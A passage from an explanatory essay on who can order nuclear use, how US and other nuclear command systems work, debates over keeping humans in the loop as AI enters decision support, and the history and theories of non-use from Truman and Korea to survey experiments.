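# The human decision to use nuclear weapons first, and what follows it

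## Who can order nuclear use, and why the first order is singled out

Nuclear command and control covers who may order the use of nuclear weapons, how the order reaches the people who fire them, and how a government stops anyone else from firing them. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None has used one in war since August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many officials and analysts think that a human must make any decision to use one in war for the first time since then. Some of them also expect that, once a nuclear war had begun, later decisions would pass to military commanders and perhaps to artificial intelligence (AI).

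Specialists call the people and systems behind such decisions nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They include the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the people and command posts that support the decision, and the links that carry orders to the forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

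Designers of nuclear command systems want a weapon always to fire when an authorized person gives a valid order, and never to fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these aims the "always/never" dilemma. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, compare all nine nuclear-armed states in these terms and observe that governments that care most about "always" tend to accept looser controls. Locks that open only with a code from higher command help prevent unauthorized use, as does the common rule that two people must act together at each critical step. Backup command posts aboard aircraft help ensure that a valid order can still be carried out. One result of these arrangements is that a president may order a launch but cannot carry it out, and the missile crews who can turn the keys are not allowed to do so without an order.

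### A US nuclear order, step by step

In the United States the president alone can order nuclear use, a power known as sole authority. The National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is not in the chain of command for a launch, but helps authenticate the order and make sure the president understands its implications.

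A nuclear order can start, in Feaver's phrase, with the military waking up the president or the president waking up the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces both paths, drawing on interviews with former officials.

If missiles are launched at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of their engines almost at once and send the data to three command centres, including the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers there estimate how likely it is that the attack is real. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, can check the satellite data. Meanwhile, the officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and finally the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call him immediately. When he wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the officer in charge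 at the Pentagon centre opens a more formal decision conference.

A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a book of strike options prepared by planners and lawyers. After Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense, officials cut it down to something a former aide likened to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can choose from it or ask for a new plan, though in a crisis planners would have time to build only a small one. He can also wait. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US policy allows a president to "ride out" an attack and reply with the forces that survive. The pressure to choose sooner comes from the short warning time. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. Detection and launch use up part of that time, and some analysts estimate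 that the president would have under ten minutes to decide.

To give the order, the US president proves his identity by reading a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". This code does not unlock the weapons. The command centre then takes about a minute to turn his choice into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and release the weapons. The crews compare the message with a sealed card from their own safe. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys, even if the other three refuse. These missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine needs about 15 minutes and the cooperation of four people, and nobody can recall either kind of missile in flight.

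If the president starts the process himself, the order follows the same route but without a deadline. Robert Kehler, who once commanded US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would first ask whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but only a few senior people would know enough to judge whether it was legal. A crew in a bunker would not know why the order was given. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Officials have sometimes improvised informal checks. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to come to him or Henry Kissinger if Richard Nixon ordered a launch, though they would have had no duty to obey Schlesinger.

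Former officials worry more about a president who acts erratically in a war than about one who orders a strike out of the blue. In a war, the case for a strike is easier to make and the president's powers as commander-in-chief are widest. Planning for nuclear use in regional wars is also growing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon intends to revise its guidance to put more weight on tactical weapons and limited nuclear use, which means using a few weapons in the hope of avoiding an all-out exchange.

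### Who decides in the other eight states

In practically every nuclear-armed state, one leader appears to hold the authority to order nuclear use, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*. The details vary by country, and outsiders are guessing at many of them. France, where the president decides alone, comes closest to the American model. In Britain only the prime minister can authorise use. Russian doctrine gives the decision to the president, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff help to prepare the order, and outside experts do not know whether either could block it.

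As of 2019, Lewis and Tertrais found more collective arrangements elsewhere. India's prime minister makes the final decision within a political council. In Pakistan, a body of ministers and military officers sought consensus but could decide by majority vote. An Israeli prime minister probably needs at least one other official, most likely the defence minister. In China, the power belongs to the Central Military Commission, or perhaps to its chairman, Xi Jinping, alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* notes that a 2004 Chinese military text allows either reading. In North Korea, Kim Jong Un makes the final decision, and a constitutional amendment of March 2026 strengthened his authority over the nuclear forces (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

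These rules apply when the leader is alive and can reach his forces. Some governments have given subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to make retaliation possible after its leaders had died.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about machines in this chain borrow their terms from work on autonomous weapons. A human is "in the loop" when nothing happens until a person approves it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reproduces the US Defense Department's 2012 definition, which applies the term to a weapon that needs an operator to select and authorise each specific target. A human is "on the loop" when the system chooses and attacks targets by itself but a person can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" when the system runs without approval or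 supervision.

Terms such as "human in the loop" fit a single drone better than a nuclear order, which has many steps that a person might or might not carry out: judging the warning, picking the option, checking the codes and turning the key. A government could keep a human at one of these steps, automate the rest, and still say it has a human in the loop. Seven nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form, but they have not agreed on a definition of it for nuclear operations.

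Shanahan describes the president's choice as the end of a long process involving many systems, some of them outside NC3. AI in those systems could shape what the president believes without anyone in the room knowing. Such decision support, which gathers, filters or ranks information and options, still leaves the human formally in the loop.

### The case for reserving the first decision

Two former US officials explained the reasoning for singling out the first decision in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast conversation. Chris McGuire had been the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms control and had worked on AI policy at the White House. Pranay Vaddi had been senior director for arms control at the National Security Council. McGuire's position contains three separate claims.

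He said that nuclear use is "a fundamental barrier that we as a species haven't crossed" since 1945, and that crossing it could open a Pandora's box of outcomes that people may or may not want, so a human has to make that decision. Once nuclear weapons start flying, he said, "all bets are off". He was sure that people would delegate decisions, and thought that AI would probably make a great many of them, "potentially even including employment decisions, but not the initial one".

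The forecast is not a recommendation. McGuire said later in the conversation that he would be comfortable, for the foreseeable future, with a bright line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, partly because, again, all bets would be off by then and autonomy would therefore add little military value.

McGuire also argued that removing the president from the initial decision would add a great deal of risk for little gain. Keeping him in it means a very stressful few minutes, but the United States has trained for them and has backups in case an attack kills its leaders. McGuire thought Russia's position differed because its leaders trust their own officers less. His argument about the United States does give a reason to treat early and late decisions differently. The president is probably alive and communication lines probably work before any weapon has exploded, but keeping him involved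 may be much harder after several have.

Vaddi argued that nuclear use is "inherently a political decision". An analyst can tell the president that destroying a certain set of targets will leave the enemy no choice but to surrender, but the president still has to judge whether the people of that country would fight on, and what would follow at home and abroad. Vaddi was responding to the host, Jordan Schneider, who had asked why AI should not come to assess intelligence and pick targets better than a sleep-deprived 25-year-old, since self-driving cars already drive better than most people. Vaddi largely granted the point about intelligence and targets, but added that if calculation were enough to decide on nuclear use, governments could have fed the war plan into a computer long ago, without AI.

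Part of Vaddi's reasoning depends on what machines can do, and Vaddi hedged that part with an "until". Shanahan goes further and holds that machines cannot replicate moral judgement or an understanding of context. The other part of Vaddi's reasoning is that the system exists so that a president brings his own experience and feelings to the choice, which would hold however much AI improved. Neither part applies only to first use. Whether to answer a second strike, or to stop, is also a political question, so Vaddi's reasoning seems to call for a human there as well.

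Vaddi also raised the possibility that, some thirty years ahead, a president might approve "option 1A" as a whole. Autonomous weapons already in the region would then find and hit their targets without further approval, so the first order would also delegate those decisions to the weapons. No US nuclear delivery system has that kind of autonomy now.

### Two meanings of "initial decision"

McGuire's phrase "the initial one" can mean either the decision that leads to the first use of a nuclear weapon by any side in a war, or a state's own first nuclear order, even if that order answers an attack. If Russia fired one nuclear weapon at a base in Europe and the US president were considering a reply, the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 would already have happened, so by McGuire's reasoning no one could predict what would follow. But no American would yet have given a nuclear order,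 and this is close to the situation for which the United States built its whole procedure.

His arguments draw on both meanings. The long record of non-use concerns first use by anyone, while the stressful few minutes and the plans for a strike on the leadership concern retaliation. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* also separates the two cases under US law. It finds little doubt that a president may answer a nuclear attack without asking Congress, but a strong argument that he needs its authorisation to pre-empt a nuclear threat that is not yet imminent. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, sees no legal barrier to first use beyond the laws of war.

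It is clearer to use "initial decision" only for first use and to call a retaliatory launch a reply. Even then, the distinction can fail in practice, because a president who launches on a false warning believes he is retaliating when he is in fact the first to use nuclear weapons.

### What would count as evidence

The barrier to nuclear use has held since 1945. The record of leaders who considered nuclear use and declined, together with surveys of what the public would accept, can help explain why it held and how firm it is. The prescription that a human must decide raises other questions. If commanders held advance authority to use nuclear weapons during the Cold War, leaders had reserved less of the first decision for themselves than the principle implies. Cases in which a person overrode a faulty machine would support the prescription, and cases in which people trusted a machine too readily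 would show the prescription's limits.

There is no direct evidence that "all bets are off", because two nuclear-armed states have never exchanged nuclear strikes. We can only draw on war games and military plans. The phrase can also mean two things. If it means that escalation, an increase in the violence or scope of the war, is almost certain, then games in which players stop after one or two strikes count against it. If it means only that nobody can predict the outcome, games that begin alike and end very differently would support it.

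McGuire's forecast of delegation is the easiest to check against written documents. Armies have written rules for releasing nuclear weapons on a battlefield, and engineers have designed systems to retaliate without a functioning leadership. Rules that let commanders keep firing after the first release, without the head of government approving each new strike, would support the forecast. Experiments with language models in simulated crises offer some early evidence on the separate question of whether AI could be trusted with such choices.

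## Truman, Korea and the start of non-use

The US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons dates from August 1945, the month they were last used in war. Harry Truman had let others run the atomic attacks on Japan, disliked what he learned about them, and took control of the next bomb himself. During the Korean War, which began five years later, he and then Dwight Eisenhower had several occasions to use the bomb against enemies who had no nuclear weapons. Neither did, so political scientists often use Korea to test their explanations for why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

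### The order of 10 August 1945

Truman never signed an order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, wrote the strike order of 25 July 1945. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. As summarised in OSTI's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*, the order directed the air force to drop the first bomb on one of four cities when the weather allowed, after about 3 August, and further bombs "as soon as made ready". The military therefore had what would later be called advance authority, with hardly any conditions, and did not need to ask the president before dropping a second or third bomb.

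Groves described Truman's own decision as "one of noninterference", a remark quoted in *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* on the history website The President and the Bomb. Even formally, the president could not decide alone, because the Quebec Agreement of 1943 required Britain's consent before the United States could use the bomb against a third country.

*What You May Not Know About Truman*, the historian Alex Wellerstein's summary of his 2025 book, argues that Truman did not understand the plan he let go ahead. Stimson had fought to keep Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list. Truman backed him and, in Wellerstein's account, came away thinking he had chosen a military base over a city. On 8 August, two days after the attack, he learned that Hiroshima was a city. By then the Nagasaki mission was under way, and he had not known that a second bomb would follow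 so soon.

On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that another bomb might be ready by 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied on the memo that it was not to be released on Japan "without express authority from the President". Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, compares this with the diary of Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary. Wallace heard Truman tell the cabinet that day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

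The evidence for the order of 10 August is much better than the evidence for what Truman had believed before it. Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, asked Wellerstein how he had convinced himself that nobody had briefed the president properly. Wellerstein pointed to Truman's journal from the Potsdam conference, where Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein takes the entry as an honest record of a misunderstanding. He also says he has found no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the strike order, though most historians assume Truman did. Wellerstein grants that the record has gaps and that he is interpreting it. If Wellerstein is wrong, Truman knew more and objected later, but the 10 August order still took the next decision away from the military.

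The order also did not rule out a third bomb. Truman had reserved the decision for himself, and four days later he seems to have been close to ordering another attack. On 14 August, hours before he heard of Japan's final surrender, he told a British diplomat that he had "no alternative" but to order one, according to National Geographic (2020). If Japan had held out for another week, the United States might well have had presidential control of the bomb but no record of non-use.

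### Custody, and a rule in writing

For the next few years Truman's control rested mainly on who held the bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave them to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and let the president direct it to hand weapons to the armed forces. The act did not say who could order their use, but as long as Truman kept the bombs with the commission, the armed forces had to ask him for them before they could use any.

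The armed services repeatedly asked Truman for custody of the bombs. When they pressed him hard in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he lectured them on why the bomb "isn't a military weapon". He said it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. He never let the military hold more than nine complete weapons, and he didn't let it hold any until 1951.

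Officials meanwhile had not agreed on who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, planning an atomic strike force, assumed that targets and timing would come from a very high level, "probably" the president. *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”*, from The President and the Bomb, traces how the question finally came up. In May 1948 the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, asked for a formal study. He thought the decision might belong to the president, to some other agent of the government, or to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) acting on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the matter had never officially come before it. One of its staff found it hard to see who could have the authority other than the president, the National Security Council or the Joint Chiefs.

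The National Security Council answered the question that September in NSC-30, a paper of fourteen paragraphs. Paragraph 13 gave the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". In the surrounding paragraphs, the council told the military to be ready to use atomic weapons "promptly and effectively" and to plan accordingly. It declined to say in advance whether or when the country would use them. It wanted no public debate on the morality of the bomb, and it wanted the Soviets never to have any reason to suspect that Washington might hold back.

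Some of the officials who commented on the paper expected a president to face pressure to use the bomb. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, warned that public opinion "might force the use of atomic weapons" on a chief executive who opposed it, because Americans would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war could prevent. The head of the State Department's European office feared that a president might have to decide on a few hours' notice. Truman had not ruled out using the bomb. A June 1952 staff study on The President and the Bomb quotes his 1949 statement that he would not hesitate to make the decision again.

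So the United States first put in writing that the president decides whether to use the bomb when many of its officials expected him to use it one day. Wellerstein thinks Truman's private purpose was different. *The Burden of the Bomb*, a review by Lauder, a former intelligence official, quotes the conclusion of Wellerstein's book that Truman gathered this authority "because he wanted the power to make sure they were not used again". That fits the lecture of July 1948, but it is an interpretation of one man's motives, and the rule would pass to successors who might not share them.

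### Korea under Truman

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend it. Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, reconstructs the nuclear side of the war from declassified military and diplomatic papers. The United States then had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had tested its first device ten months earlier and could have hit America only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling a weapon into a harbour by ship.

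On the first evening, Truman asked Vandenberg, by now the air force chief of staff, whether American planes could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could if they used atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the war, and nobody in the room objected.

That summer, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suggested asking the United Nations to approve use of the bomb, but Truman declined. Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested putting atomic weapons at the disposal of General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea. The chiefs set the idea aside, partly because they doubted MacArthur's judgement and partly because they doubted the bomb would be decisive. MacArthur told Vandenberg in July that he saw "a unique use for the atomic bomb" in cutting off Chinese troops if they entered the war. State Department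 planners concluded that the United States should use the bomb only if China or the Soviet Union entered the war and it seemed likely to be decisive. Truman did approve a show of force, sending bombers to Britain and later to Guam carrying atomic bombs without their nuclear cores, which stayed in the United States.

China entered the war with large forces in November 1950. The first of the planners' two conditions now held, and American troops were in retreat. On 30 November reporters asked Truman whether the steps he would take included the atomic bomb. According to the Truman Library (1950) transcript, he answered that they included "every weapon that we have", that the bomb's use had always been under active consideration, and that the general on the spot would decide whether to use it, "as he always has". His answer contradicted five years of his own policy. The White House issued a correction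 the same day, saying that only the president could authorise use "by law", that he had not done so, and that the commander would control only the delivery. In fact, no law reserved that decision to the president.

The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. The American diplomat Philip Jessup (1950) recorded that Truman promised not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but refused to put the promise in writing. The public communiqué weakened this promise to a desire to keep the prime minister informed.

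Truman's advisers were more cautious than his press conference remarks suggested. In mid-November State Department officials had considered using the bomb and rejected it, because it would split the United Nations coalition, reduce respect for the United States in Asia and perhaps bring war with China, and these harms would outweigh the military gain. The Joint Chiefs wanted to tell Attlee that they had "no intention" of using it unless they had to cover an evacuation or prevent a major military disaster. General Curtis LeMay, whose bombers would have carried out the attack, thought orders might come at any moment but opposed using the bomb in Korea.

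Historians disagree about what MacArthur wanted in December. Jang (2018), in *How the Korean War Put Presidents in Charge of Nuclear Weapons*, writes that he urged Washington to consider nuclear war, requested 34 bombs and asked for discretion to use them himself. Dingman, relying on the diary of MacArthur's air commander, describes MacArthur early that month as guardedly optimistic and in favour of postponing any nuclear decision. Both could be right if MacArthur changed his mind within the month. Dingman reports that in late January he refused even to consider bringing bombs forward to cover a retreat, but Jang reports that in March he asked to use them on enemy airfields.

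The most serious episode came in April 1951. Washington had reports that China was preparing an offensive and that Soviet divisions were in Manchuria, the part of China across the border from Korea. On 6 April Truman told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that enemy planes were parked wingtip to wingtip on Manchurian airfields, and asked him to release nine complete bombs to the air force. They were the first that Truman had ever handed over. He said he was not giving permission to drop them and would consult a special committee before giving it.

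Dingman found that this account was more alarming than the intelligence Truman was receiving, and suspects a second motive. Truman was about to dismiss MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his refusal to extend the war to China, and he needed the Joint Chiefs' support. Releasing the bombs showed them that he objected to MacArthur's conduct, not to a tougher strategy. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, reports that Wellerstein largely agrees and describes an unspoken bargain in which the military got custody of a few weapons and accepted civilian authority over their use.

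Truman then loosened his control over the decision to use nuclear weapons first a little. Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, received what Dingman calls qualified authority to launch atomic strikes if a major air attack came from outside Korea. The weapons were kept on Guam, well away from Ridgway's headquarters, and were returned to the United States in late June. But for a few weeks Truman, who had guarded this decision more closely than anyone, had specified in advance when a general might make it.

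### Eisenhower and the end of the war

Eisenhower took office in January 1953, when the front was deadlocked and truce talks were stuck on the exchange of prisoners. The new commander in Korea, Mark Clark, had a plan that included atomic attacks in Korea and beyond. In February he asked for atomic bombs to be placed in the region and for contingent authority to use them, as in 1951. The Joint Chiefs refused both requests.

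The National Security Council discussed nuclear options at seven meetings between February and May. The official minutes show that Eisenhower was more willing to talk about the bomb than Truman had been. In February he suggested that the area around Kaesong, a town near the front, would make a good target for tactical atomic weapons. At the end of March he admitted that Korea offered few such targets, but thought using the bomb would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory and a better line across the peninsula. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, conceded that they could not use it for the present because of world opinion. The two men agreed that somehow they would have to destroy the "tabu" around atomic weapons.

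Dingman gives more weight to what Eisenhower did. In April he saw no immediate reason to transfer bombs to the military. On 13 May he remarked that the United States "desperately" needed its European allies, and a wider war would alarm them. On 20 May the council accepted a contingency plan that included nuclear strikes on China. Eisenhower worried aloud about a Soviet attack on Japan, and agreed only that the plan was the best available if circumstances forced a bigger effort. The plan needed a year of preparation, and he did not order that work to start.

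In 1956 Dulles claimed that a nuclear warning to China had produced the armistice of July 1953. Dingman found no such warning in the record of the conversation with India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, through whom Dulles had supposedly sent it. Dulles had told Nehru that the United States would probably make a stronger military effort if the talks failed, and added that "only crazy people" could think Americans wanted to prolong the war. Joseph Stalin had died in March, and by the end of that month China had already made concessions on the prisoners.

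The commander's authority was still in question after the fighting ended. When officials planned for a renewed war in Korea, the Defense Department wanted to state that nothing restricted the commander's authority to protect his forces. Bowie, the State Department's head of planning, objected in his memorandum *Courses of Action in Korea* that this statement could be read very broadly. Defense officials told him that they did not mean it to authorise the atomic offensive in the plan.

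### Fear of a reply, and the shortage of targets

The most common explanation of non-use is deterrence, the idea that leaders hold back because the enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, the United States should have felt free to use the bomb in Korea, since neither North Korea nor China had one and their Soviet ally could barely reach American soil. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo*, a 2007 study of American decisions since 1945, starts from cases like this, including Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She also finds it puzzling that China, which had no nuclear weapons, attacked the forces of a country that had hundreds.

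Defenders of deterrence can reply that nuclear retaliation was never the only danger. Truman and Eisenhower both worried that strikes on China would bring Soviet attacks on Japan, and American strategy put the defence of Europe first. The record supports the broader claim that presidents feared a bigger war. But that fear does not clearly predict restraint, because other officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Walter Bedell Smith, the CIA director in 1951, told the National Security Council that American superiority was a wasting asset, best used before the Soviet stockpile grew. Vice President Richard Nixon argued in 1953 that drastic action might be better now than later. Fear of Soviet retaliation restrained Truman and Eisenhower partly because they chose not to reason this way.

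If deterrence is what prevents nuclear use, one nuclear strike on a country that cannot retaliate would do limited damage to the wider record of non-use. The United States and Russia would still have the same reasons not to attack each other. The danger would fall on states with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector.

Another explanation is that Korea offered few good targets for atomic weapons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, General J. Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, doubted in March 1953 that they would do much tactically. The enemy had dug in deeply along 150 miles of front, and tests the week before had shown that men in good trenches could survive very close to an explosion. Better targets did appear, at least briefly. In a declassified study, Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues concluded that a single bomb burst in the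 air over the village of Taechon on the night of 25 November 1950 could have destroyed a Chinese army of three divisions as a fighting force. However, intelligence about that army's location was poor.

The shortage of targets in Korea explains much of the generals' reluctance to use the bomb. It is a less convincing explanation for restraint against China, because Manchurian airfields packed with aircraft would have been very good targets, and American leaders gave mostly political reasons for not using the bomb there. If restraint did depend on a lack of targets, it also depended on the weapons and sensors of the time. A government with accurate, low-yield weapons and good surveillance would find more to aim at. If a government did use a nuclear weapon, others would study the results. They would see the weapon's usefulness if the strike won a battle, while a failed strike might discourage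 imitators but also make the bomb less frightening. Pentagon staff worried about that loss of fear in July 1950, when they argued that the bomb deterred more by staying unused than it could achieve in Korea.

### A taboo or a tradition

Tannenwald argues that people came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate, and that the pattern of non-use makes no sense without this nuclear taboo. She allows for luck and does not claim that the taboo explains everything. She separates three ways in which such a norm can work. A regulative effect restrains behaviour directly, as when a leader considers the bomb but holds back because using it would be wrong or because others would condemn it. A deeper, constitutive effect shapes how people see the weapon and themselves, so that "weapon of mass destruction" becomes a category and a civilised state becomes one that does not use such weapons. A permissive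 effect makes other destructive weapons look acceptable by comparison, because the taboo fixes attention on nuclear weapons.

If a taboo was forming by 1950, officials should have felt it as an obstacle even when they disliked it, and several did. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, called the bomb a "political liability" that would "frighten our allies to death". The University of Toronto's *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950) summarises a memorandum of 3 December 1950 in which Canadian diplomats contrasted soldiers, who saw the bomb as just another weapon, with a public that dreaded it. Dulles's wish to get rid of the "tabu" is perhaps the best evidence, since he had no reason to invent an obstacle to his own policy. American leaders who agonised over the atomic bomb also authorised very heavy conventional bombing of North Korea, which shows the taboo's permissive effect.

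A realist, meaning a scholar who explains state behaviour by power and interest, would say that these remarks show Acheson and Dulles worrying that allies might leave the coalition, which would have hurt the United States more than bombing trenches would have helped it. Allen's 1948 warning suggests that the public might demand the bomb's use rather than forbid it. Truman's revulsion was real, but he expressed it mostly in secret meetings, and one man's revulsion does not establish a norm. Tannenwald's framework can account for some of this, because the early taboo in Korea worked mainly by regulating behaviour from outside. Eisenhower and Dulles treated the taboo as something other people believed in, and there is little sign that it had changed their own view of the weapon.

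John Mueller, another political scientist, objects more broadly that the developed world was turning away from major war anyway and that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to this. Tannenwald answers that smaller wars continued, and that the non-use of nuclear weapons in them still needs explaining. Korea is a strong case for her, since the United States was fighting hard and losing thousands of men.

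People can break a moral rule without abolishing it, so the harm that one nuclear strike did to the prohibition would depend on the response. General outrage and punishment might even strengthen the rule. But if allies excused the strike as necessary, or if the public at home approved, others would learn that the prohibition had exceptions. Experiments and the war in Ukraine offer some evidence on how people would respond.

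T. V. Paul accepts much of this history but thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) notes that nuclear-armed states keep plans and doctrines for using the weapons, and people do not normally plan to do what they regard as unthinkable. Paul describes instead an informal tradition that grew from the weapon's terrible effects and from leaders' concern for reputation. A state that used the bomb, especially against a weaker enemy, would look reckless and cruel, set a precedent that others could cite, and give its neighbours a reason to build bombs of their own. Each year without use increases the harm a state would do itself by ending the tradition.

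Paul's account fits the documents from Korea rather well. The State Department's objections of November 1950 were almost entirely about what other countries would think, and so was Eisenhower's remark about his European allies. But in 1950 the record of non-use was only five years old, too short to matter much by itself, so the expected loss of reputation must have had another source. Tannenwald's side can say that using the bomb would have hurt America's reputation because people already thought it morally wrong. The two theories are hard to tell apart on this point, and the Korean evidence is consistent with both.

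They do differ on the effects of a breach. A tradition of non-use gets much of its force from an unbroken record, which a single use would end. The next government to consider the bomb would look at what had happened to the one that used it. If that government had won its war and was soon trading normally with everyone, the reputational damage that restrained Truman and Eisenhower would look much smaller.

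### "None" as a limit, and luck

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, drew the same line for a different reason. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that enemies in a limited war, who can hardly talk, agree on limits by looking for a stopping place that the other side will also recognise, such as a river, a border, or the complete absence of some kind of weapon. "No nuclear weapons" is such a place, but limits like "only a few", "only small ones" or "only against airfields" are not, because each side could draw them somewhere else and would be tempted to stretch them. The line depends little on physical damage, so a tiny atomic bomb would cross it even if it did less harm than an ordinary air raid.

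Korea had other limits of this kind. The United States kept its bombing campaign out of Manchuria. Washington feared air attacks on United Nations forces from outside Korea, but these never came. The Joint Chiefs built the conditional authority of 1951 around that boundary. In the record, officials talked about targets, allies and the Soviet Union, but seldom made Schelling's argument about losing the last clear place to stop. His theory may therefore better explain why the line against nuclear use lasted once it existed than why these leaders stayed behind it.

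Dulles raised the main objection to Schelling's theory before Schelling had published it. He told the National Security Council in February 1953 that the separation of atomic from other weapons was a "false distinction" which the United States should break down. Schelling could agree that the distinction was a convention and still insist that conventions restrain people who expect each other to keep them. Henry Kissinger raised a more practical challenge in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), arguing that governments could work out rules for a limited nuclear war and fight within them. The objection is that they would have to work out those rules during the war, with an enemy who wanted different ones.

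Schelling's explanation makes a first breach look worse than the others do. Once someone has used a nuclear weapon, "none" can no longer be the limit in that war, and no other number is as obvious. This is close to what Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, meant by "all bets are off", and it explains how that would happen. But the present limit emerged after the United States had dropped two bombs on cities, so people can apparently return to "none", though in 1945 only one country had the weapon and the war was over within a week of Nagasaki.

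Luck played a larger part than the theories suggest, because in each case something outside the president's control made the decision unnecessary. Truman's remark about a third bomb came on the day Japan surrendered. In December 1950 the Joint Chiefs were prepared to use the bomb to prevent a military disaster, but the front held. In 1951 Ridgway had conditional authority for atomic strikes, but the air attack that would have triggered it did not happen. In 1953 the armistice came before Eisenhower had to decide whether to begin a year of nuclear preparations.

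Luck cannot fully explain non-use, because it does not explain why leaders set such demanding conditions for using the bomb. Leaders who saw it as an ordinary weapon would not have waited for a disaster. Still, those conditions could have been met. To the extent that chance explains the record, a long run of years without nuclear use is weaker evidence of a firm norm than it appears, and a breach would mainly show how little had been restraining leaders.

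## Tests of the norm in opinion experiments and in Ukraine

Korea is a weak test of the norm against nuclear use, because the disasters that might have led Truman or Eisenhower to use the bomb never happened. Later evidence comes from opinion experiments and the war in Ukraine. For more than a decade, political scientists have asked people whether they would accept a nuclear strike in an invented crisis. In the autumn of 2022, American officials feared that Russia, which was losing ground in Ukraine, might carry out a nuclear strike.

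### Invented crises

In these survey experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a short account of a crisis, known as a vignette, and compare their answers. If people weigh costs against benefits, their support for nuclear use should rise and fall with the number of soldiers saved and the chance of success. Changing these details should make little difference if people regard nuclear use as forbidden.

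In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a scenario in which the president could attack an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria with conventional or nuclear weapons. They varied how much more effective the nuclear strike would be, and support for it rose dramatically as its advantage grew. Respondents who opposed it seem to have worried mainly about setting a precedent that other countries could follow against the United States or its allies. That worry is closer to T. V. Paul's tradition of non-use than to Tannenwald's moral taboo.

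For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans in 2015 a scenario that recast Truman's situation in 1945 as a present-day war with Iran. Respondents could continue a ground invasion, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill about 100,000 civilians. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later paper by the same authors, reports that 56% preferred the bomb. Another group read that a conventional air strike would kill the same number of civilians, and 67% of them preferred it to the invasion. Making the weapon nuclear therefore put off about one person in nine, which shows some aversion but much less than a taboo should produce.

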